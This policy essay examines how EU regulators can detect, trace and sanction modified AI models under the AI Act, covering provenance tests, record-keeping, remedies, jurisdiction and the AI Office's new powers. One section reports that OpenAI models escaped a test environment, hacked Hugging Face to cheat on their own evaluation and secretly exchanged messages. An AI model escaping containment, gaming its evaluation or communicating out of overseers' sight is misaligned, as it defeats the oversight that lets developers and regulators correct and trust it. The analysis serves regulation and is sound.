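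If a company offers a modified model as a service, a regulator can at least become a customer, send the same test questions every month and look for sudden changes in the answers. A change alone won't show whether the company retrained the model, rewrote its standing instructions or changed a filter, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask. For openly shared models, the regulator can search the hosting platforms for modified versions.

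For private models, the best remaining source of information is the cloud companies, which know who rents their chips and for how long. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential for malicious use. Regulators could use such records to find the largest modifications. Crossing the one-third threshold for the largest Llama model would take millions of chip-hours, which would be hard for a cloud company to miss. But a run the size of the insecure-code experiment, on a 70-billion-parameter model, takes only about 0.7 chip-hours on the Commission's assumptions.

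Cloud records therefore suit a rule based on compute, but they would miss nearly all of the small changes that can remove a model's safeguards. They also don't cover anyone who uses their own chips.

### Identifying the original model

A regulator needs to identify the original model because the modifier's duties usually depend on it. Most model pages on Hugging Face don't document a parent, and licences are an unreliable clue to it. Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, found that descriptions on the site gave limited information about datasets, bias and licences. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into the software that uses them and found that 35.5%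 of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare the models themselves. If the regulator has both sets of weights, it can use a method from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The order of the artificial neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, because an engineer can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers have no reason to share an order, but a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's. The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one of them many times and measures again. If k of m shuffled copies are at least as similar as the real one, then

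p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

is the probability of getting a match this good by chance if the models are unrelated. With 999 shuffled copies, none of them as similar, p is 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues tried tests of this kind on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after a lot of fine-tuning. The team also designed a version that works even if someone rearranges a model's weights to hide its origin, but its error rate no longer has an exact mathematical guarantee.

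When a company offers a model as a service, the regulator can normally see only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test from answers alone whether one model was derived from another. The test gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived.

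Those rates would be worse in a search of a whole platform, where most models are unrelated to the one in question. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 models for descendants of one faulty model, and 1,000 of them are descendants. A test that finds 85% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives

0.85 × 1,000 = 850 correct matches
0.01 × 99,000 = 990 false ones

More than half of the flagged models would be false positives. A sensible regulator would use the easier test to choose which models to investigate, then compare their weights before accusing anyone.

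Regulators can't rely on comparing weights to detect distillation, because the smaller model can start from its own random weights. A LoRA adapter contains none of the original weights, although its dimensions narrow down which models it could fit. Even when two models' weights can be compared directly, the result can be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and no neutral body had the authority to examine both models and decide. The AI Office could do this for models on the EU market, but it would first need to publish its test and the error rates, because a company facing a fine will challenge them.

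### Finding out who did it

EU food law has a useful record-keeping rule called "one step back, one step forward". Since 2005, food businesses have had to know who supplied them and which other businesses they supplied. They don't have to document the whole chain, and shops don't have to record individual shoppers. If inspectors find contaminated flour in a bakery, they ask the bakery which mill it came from, then ask the mill which other bakeries bought it.

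A similar rule for AI would require anyone who modifies a model to record the original model and version, and which businesses received the modified one. If a test then revealed a fault in a popular open-weight model, a regulator could use the records to find the hospitals and banks that use models derived from it. Hosting platforms could require uploaders to name the parent model before publishing, and could run an ancestry test on models that become popular.

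Small gaps in such records quickly add up. If people document each link with probability q, and the links are independent, the chance of tracing a model back through n links is

qⁿ

If 40% of models have a documented parent, roughly the share on Hugging Face, a regulator could trace 6% of models that are three steps from the original (0.4³ = 0.064). If 90% do, it could trace 73%.

Food records work partly because food gets used up, whereas anyone who has a model can copy it as often as they like. An uploader can also open an account under a false name. A court can order the platform to hand over any email address and connection records it has, but these often lead only to another anonymous service.

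Tracing a model is easier if the developer has given it to a limited number of known customers rather than published its weights. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral soon said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2.

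If someone modifies a model at home and never shares it, no supplier or customer has a record of the change. A regulator would normally learn of it only by accident, for instance when police seize the computer during another investigation. The UK's proposed offence on tools for making child abuse images would help at that point, because possessing such a tool would be enough to commit the offence.

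### Proving that the change crossed the legal line

If the regulator finds the modifier, it must still compare the compute used for the modification with the original training compute to apply the one-third rule. Even an honest modifier may know neither figure.

Many developers don't publish their training compute. The AI Act's annexes include training compute in the documentation a provider prepares for the AI Office, but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model. The AI Office can therefore obtain a figure that modifiers need but can't get. Even the AI Office may not have it for many open-source models, because those without systemic risk are exempt from this paperwork. The Commission could partly fix this by publishing each large model's threshold for modifiers, rounded enough to protect business secrets.

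The modifier's own figure can be just as uncertain. A customer of a fine-tuning service usually pays by the token and may not know how many parameters the model has, which the usual formula requires. A company that does its own training may have shared its chips between several projects, abandoned some runs, or kept no record of the text it generated for reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may also lack the information about the original model needed to judge the risk of a change.

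The AI Office also lacks a good way to check what companies tell it. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Cloud invoices would be a good start, because they come from another company and are hard to falsify afterwards.

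Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model to assess whether that provider is complying. A modifier below the compute threshold isn't a provider, so if a modifier refuses to answer, the Commission may need evidence that the modifier crossed the threshold before it can compel the modifier to supply that evidence. Lawmakers could remove this circularity by letting the Commission ask anyone who places a modified model on the market how much compute they used.

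Even if a regulator traced a dangerous modification to its maker, in most cases it would find that the maker had broken no rule for model providers. The version of Llama that a company fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, for example, was far below the threshold for those rules.

### What a regulator can order

If a modifier has broken a rule, the regulator's options depend on who holds the weights.

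| Remedy | Model behind a company's service | Openly shared model | Model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | The company switches the model off | The platform removes the page, but downloaded copies remain | Nothing to take down |
| Fine | Effective if the company has assets or customers within reach | Works against a known firm, rarely against an anonymous uploader | Possible only after someone identifies the user |
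| Market restriction | The company blocks customers in that country | Platforms can block the page there, but people can get copies elsewhere | Little effect |
| Deletion order | Works if the company holds the only copies | Binds only the people named in it | Hard to verify without searching the computer |

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. The order was a strong remedy because the company lost the benefit of what it had done, but it depended on the company not having shared the models with others.

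Public weights can remain available after a company withdraws them or a regulator restricts the company's service. When the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, copies that other people had made stayed available. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them without the company's involvement.

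A conventional recall also requires a way to reach the product's owners. A car maker can write to them, and most bring the car in because they want working brakes. Someone who deliberately downloaded a model without safeguards does not want to return it. A recall notice would be more useful for accidental faults. If a popular fine-tuned model turned out to give dangerous medical advice, most clinics using it would gladly replace it, but someone would need to know which clinics to notify.

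### Modifiers abroad and behind subsidiaries

The modifiers are spread across the world, and the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

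The threat of losing European customers works better than fines. A company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU has good reason to answer the Commission's letters, even if it could ignore a fine. A hobbyist outside the EU who earns nothing from a model has no such reason, so the regulator's best option is to ask the platform hosting the model to act.

A company may also be able to reduce its potential fine by modifying models through a subsidiary. Suppose a group with an annual turnover of €20 billion sets up a small firm to modify models, and that firm breaks the rules. The maximum fine is €600 million (3% of turnover) if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, but only €15 million if it counts the small firm's alone, and the firm may go bankrupt before paying even that. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiary as a single undertaking, but Article 101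 of the AI Act refers to the provider's turnover, so the group could argue in court that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards its $500 million threshold.

A group could also divide the training among several subsidiaries so that none of them crosses the one-third threshold. The regulator would need ownership records to add their modifications together, and some countries make those records hard to get.

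### What the EU has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can fine providers for breaking the rules, and also for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

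The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the evaluators ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The evaluators can also make the provider turn off logs that would show what they are testing. With the weights, the Commission's experts could test how dangerous a modified version might become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

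In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can also ask to see the file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

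According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission normally starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these aren't enough.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to Mätzler. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. This was sensible, because a regulator learns least about companies it has no contact with.

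There is no public evidence that the AI Office has targeted anyone for modifying another developer's model. The Commission did not publish the full list of companies it questioned (张颖, 2026, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*), so a company that mainly adapts other developers' models could be on it. But the known questions concern safety, copyright and transparency at model providers, and the public cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own models. The one-third rule also leaves very few modifiers for the AI Office to pursue.

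By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. It had not announced a fine or a market restriction under the Act's rules for these models. In September, its spokesman had mentioned recalls, but only for extreme cases.

Critics think this is too slow. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's most serious incident from a company blog post (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Commission officials told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public (Foo, 2026, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Either way, the Commission learned of the incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

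Understaffing is a more convincing complaint. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, though some of them may be among the 36 already counted in its evaluation unit. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

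Four months is too short to judge the pace of fines. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first case against a large platform within months but fined nobody in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against the social network X, came in December 2025, two years after that case began. A developer can retrain and replace its model several times in two years, so for AI the interim measures may matter more than the fines.

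### Models that never leave the company

Stan reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. One was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. The incident therefore raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model its developer has never released.

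OpenAI staff saw models escaping the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to the company's report, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. 张颖 cites outside security experts who say that OpenAI also continued training after noticing that models were secretly exchanging messages, so that the behaviour became part of the weights. If so, OpenAI's retraining made a model more dangerous before any outsider could test it.

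The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply at this stage (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A Commission official partly disagreed, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

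Scannell's reading is closer to the wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and nobody would normally say that a laboratory had supplied a virus that escaped. The Commission's reading also has a practical weakness, because it applies only after something has gone wrong, and a duty to assess risks is most useful before an escape.

Other arguments for covering some in-house models are stronger. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that keeping a model in-house does not guarantee that it falls outside the Act. Recital 97 partly supports this. It excludes a company's own model from the market rules only if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A developer that relies on an unreleased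 model to build and test its next product would struggle to show that the model is not essential.

The Commission's view of retraining offers another way to regulate internal models. Under its guidelines, a provider's later training never creates a new model. An internal research model retrained from one that the company already sells in the EU may therefore legally be the same model, and the exemption for testing *before* release would be hard to apply. The rule lets developers retrain without starting again, but it would also prevent them from treating an internal version as a separate, unregulated model. No court has considered this argument, and it wouldn't work for a model that the company trained from scratch and never sold.

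The answer also affects which incidents the Commission learns about. Herbosch (2026) concludes in another Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Commission's panel of scientific experts is concerned that many incidents go unreported. A clear duty to report any serious incident involving a systemic-risk model, released or not, would remove the doubt about future incidents.

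The AI Office would rarely know that a business such as a bank had fine-tuned a model for its own staff, even where the Act covers that model, whereas it knows about OpenAI's. Banking supervisors already inspect banks and could ask about such models, as could the authorities that inspect hospitals and insurers. These inspectors are therefore more likely than the AI Office to find a modified model.

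### What partial enforcement can achieve

Regulators can reach companies that sell a service, firms with assets or customers in their territory, large hosting platforms, and deployers such as hospitals. They can seldom reach an anonymous uploader, and almost never someone who modifies a downloaded model at home. A sceptic might conclude that honest companies would bear the burden of the rules while dangerous people ignored them.

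Most laws work without catching everyone who breaks them. Tax authorities miss some people who work for cash, but they still collect most of the tax. Downloads are so concentrated that a platform could cover most of what people use by checking only its most popular models. Rules would also change the behaviour of companies that harm people by accident, such as a firm that never tested its assistant on questions about gas leaks, because those companies can be found and want to stay in business.

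This reply is strong for harms that grow with the number of users. If a platform removes a tool for making sexual deepfakes and the number of people using it falls by 90%, many fewer people become victims, even though the tool still exists. It is weak for harms that a single person could cause. Suppose ten people want a model that will help them build a biological weapon, and each has a 50% chance of finding a surviving copy. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in finding it is

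1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Cutting each person's chance to 10% would still leave a 65% chance that somebody gets it. For that kind of risk, a regulator would have to act before the weights are public, while one identifiable company still holds all the copies.
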